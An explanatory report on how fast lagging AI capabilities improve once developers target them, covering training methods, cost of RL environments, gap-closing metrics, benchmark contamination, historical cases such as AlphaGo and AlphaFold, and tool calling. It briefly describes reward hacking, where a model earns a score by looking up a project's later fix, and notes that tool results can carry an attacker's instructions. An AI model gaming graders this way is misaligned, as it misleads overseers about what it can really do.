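# How quickly neglected AI capabilities catch up once developers work on them

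## What it means for a capability to be neglected and then targeted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to follow the text so far. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models' abilities are uneven, so one may solve hard competition mathematics problems and still misread a simple chart. Some of these weaknesses lasted for years, then shrank quickly after laboratories began to train, build and test models with the aim of fixing them.

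A neglected domain is a kind of task for which leading developers have done little dedicated training, engineering or testing. Targeted effort is data, training, engineering or testing that a developer aims at one kind of task. How quickly targeted effort improves performance in a neglected domain matters in practice, because a low score today is poor evidence of next year's performance if a few months of work would remove the weakness.

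### How training makes abilities uneven

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge body of general text, much of it from the internet. At each point the model predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more likely. The mix of text largely determines what the model becomes good at during this stage, so it can end up good at contract law or bad at Yoruba without anyone having decided that it should.

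Post-training covers everything after that first pass. Developers show the model worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. They also give it scored tasks and reinforce the behaviour that scores well (reinforcement learning). Post-training alone can improve a model a great deal. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained base, GPT-4o, and they attribute 18 months of gains to post-training.

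Training mostly improves the specific skills it targets. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found that models' skills were uneven and that a model's size had no significant link to its partial-credit answers. It attributes this to models acquiring linguistic skills piecemeal in post-training, with little transfer between them. That explanation is inferred from comparing finished models, but it fits developers' practice of adding training for one kind of task at a time.

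In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this unevenness, which they call jaggedness. They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks, with z clipped at a limit such as plus or minus 3 so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the result. A model with the same z on every task scores 0.

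In a worked example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. The profile became smoother because the model improved on the visual puzzles, where its raw score rose from 41% to 75%. Two tasks are little evidence about the whole model, and Morris and colleagues chose them only to illustrate the method. They also suggest, without testing it, that broader pre-training data may smooth a profile, while reinforcement learning and fine-tuning may make it more uneven by improving particular skills. Presumably the effect of that training depends on which skills the developer targets, since it can improve weak skills as well as strong ones.

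### Four levers

A developer who wants to improve a model's performance in a lagging domain can supply new data, build reinforcement learning environments, change the model's inputs or tools, or find better ways to elicit abilities the model already has. The costs of these methods differ by orders of magnitude.

**New data** means more or better examples of the task. Specialists who provide it are expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists advertised hourly rates of $400 for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Kourabi and Patel say expert contracts usually last three months or more, which suggests how long this work takes. Data meant for pre-training takes even longer to have an effect because it can't be used until the next big training run. Even a large amount of data doesn't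 guarantee that a model will learn a task. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model, GPT-2, trained on up to 10 billion fragments of web text. It never learned some grammatical patterns, and on one it improved and then got worse.

**Reinforcement learning environments** are simulated tasks that a model practises, with automatic scoring that rewards success. For example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader would compare the result with a reference solution. Prices run from hundreds of dollars for a task to hundreds of thousands for a faithful copy of a complicated product. The developer needs time to build the copy, write the tasks and prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the grader, but can reuse the environment on every later model.

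**Changes to inputs or tools** alter what the model receives, such as sharper images or longer documents, or what it can do, such as use a calculator or a web browser. They can require very little training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews such improvements by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. This took about 0.1% as much computation as the model's original training. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Once a tool exists, this kind of change can improve a capability quickly, but teaching a model to accept a new kind of input, such as images,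 takes more work.

**Elicitation** means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompts, tools or light training. This can take as little as an afternoon. For example, asking a model to reason step by step requires no training, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that it makes each answer about ten times as expensive to run. On many tests, it improved results more than a ninefold increase in training computation would.

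Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give an example of light training. They compared small mathematics models that had been pre-trained but had no specialised reasoning training with fine-tuned versions that led by 27 percentage points on average. They then gave every model brief reinforcement learning on a single solved example, followed by practice on the test questions with no answers supplied, using the model's own majority answer as the target. The lead almost disappeared, which suggests that much of what the fine-tuning had added was familiarity with the format. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their advantage, so their fine-tuning had added more than familiarity.

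Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from other researchers' papers, left out the cost of labour, and said they had little confidence in any single figure. They also found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but that finding dates from 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large expense of its own.

### The trade in practice tasks

The best public account of that expense comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and at newer and leading laboratories. The most common estimate for a single task was $200 to $2,000, and $20,000 was rare. They cite a SemiAnalysis figure of around $20,000 for each simple website copy, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. Contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter, and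 exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

These sums are small compared with the cost of computation. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training, so a cheap, badly made task wastes more money on computation than it saves. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. If money limits how many neglected domains a laboratory can take on, the price of tasks is probably a smaller constraint than the cost of computation.

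Developers targeted mathematics and code first because they are easy to grade. The interviewees described a move towards office work, such as filing expense reports, making slides and updating customer records in Salesforce. One founder said that laboratories favour what is valuable and quantifiable, and that office tasks are both. Another said mathematics problems are easy to produce but transfer less well to other abilities. Later deals fit this move towards office work. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports the purchase of a startup that had copied hundreds of business applications for models to practise in. Mercor's chief executive said that a model can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells such tasks, but it suggests that the domains likely to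 stay neglected are those that are hard to score and those nobody expects to pay for.

Two technical limits came up repeatedly. One is reward hacking, in which the model earns the score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the finished fix in a software project's later history. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision. The other is that the model must already succeed sometimes. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so if every attempt fails, there is no better one to reinforce. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

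A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 6%, and most of the practice teaches the model nothing. A domain in which models always fail therefore needs easier tasks or worked examples first, while one in which they occasionally succeed is ready for rapid improvement, even though their scores may look equally hopeless.

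### Measuring how much of a gap has closed

Comparing domains requires a common yardstick. The share of the gap closed is

(s1 − s0) / (h − s0)

where s0 is the best AI score at the start, s1 is the best score later, and h is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test. Take an invented test on which the best model scores 20 at first and 60 two years later, while people score 70. The gap was 50 points, the models gained 40, and the share closed is 40/50, or 80%.

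The answer depends heavily on which people took the test. If specialists score 90, the same progress closes only 40/70 of the gap, or 57%. The formula also doesn't include time, so a claim about speed needs the two dates.

Percentage points cause a subtler problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score on a test as an S-shaped function of ability:

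score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the test's questions varies. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Rearranging gives C − D = (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. With α set to 1, going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units of capability. Going from 85% to 95% takes 1.21 units, and going from 89% to 99% takes 2.50, about six times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

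This hardly matters in the invented example, because all the scores lie in the middle of the curve. But suppose a model climbs from 20 to 90 on a test where people score 98. It has closed 90% of the gap by the formula, but only 68% on the ability scale. The evaluator METR avoids this problem by using time horizons to compare domains. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

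Real tests also contain mistakes, which lower the highest score a model can legitimately earn below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real software, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit to find out whether the models or the test were at fault. The audit covered a 27.6% subset of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole test, had checks that reject correct solutions. Yet *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on software design, cites a top score of 97% by September 2026. Models must by then have been passing most of the faulty tasks too, which is easier for a model whose training data included the original repair. At that point the test is saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish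 between models.

### Inferring effort from outside

Developers seldom publish what they train for, so outsiders have to infer it. Barber and Denain write that laboratories build environments in-house partly to keep their priorities confidential.

Technical reports on training, where they exist, are the most direct evidence that a developer has targeted a capability. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the software-sharing site GitHub. A product launch shows that serious work began no later than the launch date. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. Job advertisements and contract news, such as the lawyers' rates and the Deeptune purchase, show what kind of work money is being spent on but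 rarely identify the buyer or the amount.

The test results published with new models are the easiest evidence to collect. *SLR-Eval* surveyed 39 flagship releases from October 2025 to October 2026 and found 26 software tests among them. In 24 of these, the model receives a finished description of what the program should do, and the grader checks only whether the code matches it. The releases reported no test of whether a model can work out what a program should do. *SLR-Eval* built a test of this skill from design debates in projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The best of 23 agents scored 0.447 out of 1, far below the near-perfect scores on bug repair.

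However, a missing test score is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent leading models report no score on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The most likely reason is that the tests have become too easy, though cost or marketing could also explain an omission. It helps somewhat to look for scores that are unusually high or low for a model's overall capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of what each company optimises for, which seems right.

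### Three rival explanations

When the score in a neglected domain jumps after a developer starts working on it, that work may have caused the jump. Other possible causes are spillover, a change to the test or harness, and training to the test. Anyone claiming rapid catch-up has to account for these alternatives.

Spillover is improvement in one domain that comes from general progress or from effort aimed at another. It is clearly common. Scores on different tests rise together so regularly that the single capability number in Ho and colleagues' model predicts most of the variation on well-covered tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations. Companies may work on many domains at once, buying data for each, in which case the correlation comes from targeted effort. Or there may be a general factor, something like IQ. As evidence of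 some real transfer, Epoch AI notes that models improved on puzzles from an undisclosed game, though it is unlikely that anyone trained them on that game. The most convincing cases of targeted catch-up are therefore those in which a domain lagged behind the general trend and then improved faster than it.

A score can also rise while the model stays the same. One cause is a change to the harness, the software that controls a model's instructions, tools, step limit and memory during a test. Allowing more steps on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, may be enough to raise the result. Repairing a test's questions can also raise scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, and it flagged major flaws in 25.7% of them. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average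 performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The agent makes mistakes, and found only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of another test had fixed independently. It flagged 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, so scores for safety-relevant behaviour may be among the least reliable.

Training to the test has a milder form, optimising towards a test without seeing its questions, and a more serious one, in which the questions enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls these "benchmaxxing" and "benchleaking". Its researchers looked for benchmaxxing by rerunning a comparison of 89 programming tasks with slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 percentage points lower on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder, but models that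 had learned the general skill should have lost less.

The evidence for leaked questions is much harder to dismiss. The researchers gave pre-trained models a few solved examples and one new question, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, in order, with their answers and in one case a typing error. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its average across 20 tests was 85.17, the highest of four models. When every leaked question was marked wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions unaided.

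## Go, speech, translation and protein structure before large language models

Before large language models, AI advanced suddenly in the board game Go, speech recognition, machine translation and protein structure prediction. Although other researchers had worked on all four problems for decades, people often cite these advances as examples of what happens when a rich laboratory turns to a neglected problem, because a large company's laboratory was behind each one.

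### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. Chess programs had become superhuman by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. That approach failed in Go because there are about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), a study for the research group AI Impacts, dates the first Go program to 1968. By 1987 programs were better than human beginners. The next big advance, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end, and spends more of its time on the moves that do well. By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, ranked at 6 dan on the online server KGS, the level of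 a very strong amateur but well below a professional.

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, then built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which describes the program, has 20 authors, including people who already knew the field well. Silver had published on Go search in 2007, and Huang had published with the creator of Crazy Stone in 2010. Four members of the team released a first neural network for choosing Go moves in December 2014, about ten months before AlphaGo beat a professional.

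AlphaGo combined three components:

- A policy network proposes moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and predicted the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
- A value network estimates who will win from a given position. At first it memorised the outcomes of the human games, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.
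- A tree search uses both networks to look ahead. At each step it picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result of that move so far and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural and gradually shifts to moves that work. It scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.

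Training AlphaGo took about a month on 50 graphics processors. It then won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By that date, Go programs had taken more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, and DeepMind's project accounted for about three of those years.

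### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a program's win over a Go professional was at least a decade away. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

AI Impacts measures such jumps by asking how many years of progress at the earlier rate they represent. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the most notable jump between 1984 and 2018 was worth four years, and that none was worth more than ten. For Go, the same method gives different results depending on which period sets the earlier rate. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of 1,929 and AlphaGo on a single machine had 2,890. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games, and corresponds to roughly one amateur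 rank.) AlphaGo's lead was therefore about four ranks. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011 and was at 6 dan in 2015, and at that pace a gain that size would have taken about 17 years. But progress had been much faster just after 2006. GnuGo, which uses the older search methods, had a rating of 431. If programs rose from there to Crazy Stone's level in the nine years to 2015, AlphaGo's lead was worth only about six years.

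The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion in a passage quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argues that gradual technical progress doesn't guarantee gradual progress in ability, because AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance with very little innovation over earlier AI technology. DeepMind's own tests of partial versions complicate this argument by showing that there were intermediate strengths, though outsiders saw only the full system. AlphaGo scored 2,416 without its value network, 2,177 without the quick games, and 2,077 with a much simpler substitute for its policy network. All three scores were above Crazy Stone's rating but far below the full system's.

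Hardware explains part of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors, while single-machine AlphaGo had 48, plus eight graphics processors for its networks. A version of AlphaGo with more than 20 times as much hardware was only 250 points stronger, or about one rank.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was already a large industrial research field, and IBM had worked on it for decades. The field's standard test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Systems are scored by word error rate, the number of words they get wrong, leave out or add, divided by the number of words spoken.

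Until about 2010, most speech recognition systems used statistical models called Gaussian mixtures to match short slices of sound to fragments of speech. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that deep neural networks could do this better on a small test. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) at Microsoft then applied the idea to telephone speech in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a network of seven hidden layers and kept most of the rest of the system. With the same 309 hours of training recordings, the error rate on Switchboard fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. A conventional system trained on 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data, still had a higher error rate of 17.1%.

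Closing the rest of the gap took six years. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. But *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM, 2017) measured people again and found that careful transcribers had an error rate of only 5.1%, against 5.5% for IBM's system. Microsoft reached 5.1% later that year. If 5.1% is the human baseline, the first neural system had closed about 40% of the gap in one step.

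Even then, parity held only for this kind of call. On CallHome, a companion set of conversations mostly between relatives and friends, IBM's system had a word error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for people.

### Google's neural translation system

Google had offered machine translation for about a decade when it replaced its method in 2016. The old phrase-based system split each sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations for each in tables built from millions of translated documents, and chose the combination that read best. It handled grammatical links between distant words badly because it never represented the sentence as a whole.

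Neural translation had started to compete two years earlier, in 2014, when Google's Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained a network that scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the production version. One eight-layer network encodes the source sentence, and another writes the translation one word fragment at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the second network weigh different parts of the source at each step. Training for English to French took six days on 96 graphics processors, and the paper has 31 authors.

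Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the average rose from 3.69 to 4.26, compared with 4.64 for human translators. This closed 60% of the gap, and the figure ranged from 58% to 87% across six language directions. The raters saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, so they could not judge consistency across a whole document. The test also covered only languages with plentiful translated text, and translation of small languages took longer to reach comparable quality.

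Google already had the users, the data and a strong translation team. The gain came from a better method, most of it published within the previous two years, and from the engineering needed to make that method fast enough for a public service.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 researchers have competed every two years to predict proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences alone, in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers use unpublished structures that laboratories have solved or are about to solve, so contestants can't look up the answers.

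The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its true position. They repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four results, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the atoms fall within the four distances, the score is 70. A random guess scores 20 to 30, and above about 50 the overall fold is right. Experimental error limits scores to about 90 in practice.

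Progress was slow for years but had picked up before DeepMind entered the field. Most methods searched for pairs of amino acids that had mutated together over evolution, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2018 contest, the organisers report that the precision of these contact predictions had been stuck near 20% for many years (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). Better statistics raised it to 47% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018, when several groups did about equally well.

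DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018, with about ten researchers, and won. Its system, AlphaFold, used a neural network to estimate the probability of each range of distances between pairs of amino acids, as Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into a smooth energy function and adjusted the chain to minimize the energy. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, called the result roughly "two CASPs in one" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018). He estimated that the runner-up improved as much as expected in a normal two-year round, and that AlphaFold beat the runner-up by about the same amount.

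DeepMind completely rebuilt the system for 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables, one of related protein sequences and one of pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly updates each from the other. The updates build in geometric constraints, such as the rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final module moves and rotates each amino acid separately until they form a structure, which goes back into the network for refinement. DeepMind trained the whole network directly on errors in the final positions, and also on its own confident predictions for about 350,000 proteins of unknown structure.

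AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best group. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that one assessor, while the entrants were still anonymous, remarked that this group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. In their overview of the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) judge about two-thirds of the best predictions competitive with experiment, and other groups did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets. For the hardest targets, the typical best score rose from a little over 60 in 2018 to about 85, which closed roughly 80% of the gap to the baseline of 90 in two years.

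AlQuraishi had expected most predictions to pass 90 only in the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he notes that the next best group performed about as well as he had forecast for the field. This is the closest available estimate of what would have happened without DeepMind, and it suggests that the company saved most of a decade. AlphaFold 2's win was in predicting single protein chains. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved little that year, and AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

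### How far these domains were neglected

AlQuraishi asks how such an important problem could be "so badly neglected". It did not lack researchers. In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries entered CASP, and he puts the number of academic researchers in the low hundreds. Pharmaceutical companies, however, stayed away, even though the problem mattered more to them than to Google. Go had far fewer researchers but had competing commercial programs, while speech and translation had both large academic communities and corporate laboratories. Protein structure is the only one of the four that major AI developers had clearly neglected, and even there the academic groundwork was extensive.

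The AlphaFold team probably gained more from testing ideas quickly beforehand than from the computing power used in its final training runs, which were not enormous. AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores for about 11 days, which AlQuraishi considered a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. The team had both the computers and the engineers to run experiments quickly, and it arrived at its simple 2018 method after trying and discarding more complicated ones. AlQuraishi guesses that half of the 2018 gain came from ideas and half from engineering, and he adds that academic laboratories employed almost no well-paid software engineers.

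Academic groups also coordinated poorly. They kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so they learned from one another only every two years. In 2018 Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances, as DeepMind did, but used a simple folding procedure. Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding procedure but gave it cruder information about which amino acids touched. AlQuraishi thinks combining the two approaches might have rivalled AlphaFold. At DeepMind, by contrast, experienced full-time staff worked towards one shared result, and the 2020 summary listed 18 joint first authors.

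Later results help separate these causes. By 2020, other groups' automatic servers roughly matched the best results of 2018. In July 2021, less than eight months after DeepMind presented its AlphaFold 2 results, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* described an academic system that approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy using related ideas. DeepMind did not publish its full method until that month, so the academic team had developed its system from the outline DeepMind gave at the contest. Academics could not have followed so quickly if computing power had been the main obstacle. They seem to have lacked a working method and an organisation suited to finding one.

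DeepMind needed about four years to reach its 2020 protein structure result, but it started with more than two decades of blind contests, around 100,000 known structures and a method that was already improving. A laboratory that enters a field without these things would probably take longer.

### Failed entries and the selection problem

All four cases are famous because they worked. They show that targeted effort can close a gap quickly, but not how often it does, because failed attempts attract less attention and companies have little reason to publicise them.

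The laboratories also choose their problems. AlQuraishi observes that DeepMind prefers problems with clear objectives, plenty of data and a central difficulty that machine learning can address. Any capable team is likely to solve such problems quickly, so some of the speed comes from good selection and timing.

IBM's attempt to use Watson in cancer care is a well-documented failure. Watson was a question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began building a treatment adviser on it. University of Texas auditors reported in 2016 that the project had cost $62.1 million, and the hospital never put the adviser into clinical use. The auditors examined contracts and payments and gave no opinion on whether the technology worked. But according to internal IBM documents reported on by the health news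 site STAT in 2018, a separate Watson product, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, made unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations and was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real records.

IBM had money, engineers and a famous system, so a shortage of resources is a poor explanation for Watson's trouble in oncology. Oncology lacked the clear measure of success that the four successful fields had. A Go game has a winner, and a laboratory can measure a protein's structure, but doctors disagree about the best treatment and may wait years to learn whether it worked. That makes both training and testing much harder. Self-driving cars also progressed slowly despite heavy investment. Estimating how often large AI laboratories succeed would require a list of the domains they entered, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

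## Calling software tools and functions

Unlike cancer treatment, tool calling has a clear measure of success. A program can check whether a model's request to another program has the right format, and often whether it had the right effect. Developers began seriously training general-purpose models for tool calling in 2023. Within three years, the best models went from getting the format wrong on most complicated requests to completing nearly every task in one simulated help desk.

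### What a tool call is

A language model only produces text, so it can't look up an order or send an email by itself. Developers therefore give it descriptions of functions, small programs that it can ask the surrounding software to run. A shop's function might have this description:

```
{"name": "get_order",
 "description": "Look up an order by its number.",
 "parameters": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}}}
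```

If a customer asks whether order 4471 has arrived, the model can reply with a structured request instead of a sentence:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471"}}
```

The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input:

```
{"order_id": "4471", "status": "delivered", "items": ["water bottle"]}
```

The model can now answer the customer or make another call, for example to arrange a return. All three pieces are in JSON, a common format for writing data as labelled fields. Because results go straight into the model's input, they can also contain an attacker's instructions. If a program offers no functions, the model has to operate it through the screen, which is a separate skill.

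A tool call has to be valid JSON with the expected fields and types. The model also needs the judgement to choose the right tool at the right moment, fill in the right arguments, and stop when the task is complete.

### From prompts to training

In 2022 and early 2023, developers mostly got models to use tools by prompting them. In a method called ReAct, the model writes a line of reasoning and then a command, and a separate program finds the command in the text and runs it. This fails if the model leaves out a bracket or invents a function name.

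Researchers soon tried training models to use tools instead. Toolformer, the small model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, came out in early 2023. A few months later a team at Berkeley trained Gorilla, which wrote calls to more than a thousand machine learning programs from their documentation. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained for function calling. Developers supplied function descriptions in a fixed format, and the model responded with either text or a function call.

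Worked examples of single calls don't teach a model much about recovering from an error five steps into a task. For that, developers turned to reinforcement learning on whole sequences of calls, in which the model attempts the entire task and the reward depends on the result. *MUA-RL* (2025) includes the user's side of the conversation in this practice. *RC-GRPO* (2026) adapts the common method of comparing several attempts at the same task, which gives each attempt an advantage of

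(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is the attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then reinforces all the choices in a successful attempt, including those several steps before the end.

Before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, developers wrote a separate connection for almost every pairing of an application with a tool. MCP gives tools a uniform way to list their functions, receive arguments and return results. By 2026 it had become the standard, according to *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). A shared standard probably makes training more useful, since what a model learns on one set of tools now applies to many others, but it doesn't by itself make a model better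 at choosing tools.

### Constrained decoding and the form of a call

Developers can guarantee the form of a call without relying on the model. Constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities for the next token (a word fragment or symbol). It sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

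where the sum runs over all allowed tokens u. Suppose a format requires a number after "quantity", and the model assigns 50% to the digit 2, 10% to the digit 3 and 40% to a quotation mark, which would begin a word. The software rules out the quotation mark, so 2 rises to 83% and 3 to 17%. The output will certainly be a number. If the customer wanted two bottles, there is still a 17% chance of ordering three.

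OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company's API turns a developer's format into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what, and recalculates the allowed tokens after each new one. A grammar can keep track of brackets nested to any depth, which simpler rule systems generally can't. Preparing a new format usually takes less than ten seconds, and later requests reuse the result.

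The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40% on OpenAI's own test of complicated formats. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such formats, scored 93%, closing at least 88% of the gap to a perfect score. Adding constrained decoding, which enforces the format, raised the score to 100%. Some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o must come from general progress, but OpenAI published no figure that separates this from the effect of the dedicated training.

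The last few percentage points mattered commercially, because software that fails on 7% of requests is hard to build on. They also could have come sooner. The programmer Willison notes in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the release, that open-source tools such as jsonformer already gave this guarantee for models people could run themselves. OpenAI's guarantee has exceptions, such as when the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit, and it doesn't cover the values inside the fields.

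### The Berkeley leaderboard

The Gorilla team also built the test that became the standard for function calling. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that parses each call into a tree of its parts, such as the function's name and arguments, and checks the tree without running the function. This makes it practical to test thousands of functions. In March 2024, the team's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten, according to Willison's *13th March 2024* (2024). In 2025, Patil and colleagues reported that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory, changing circumstances and long sequences.

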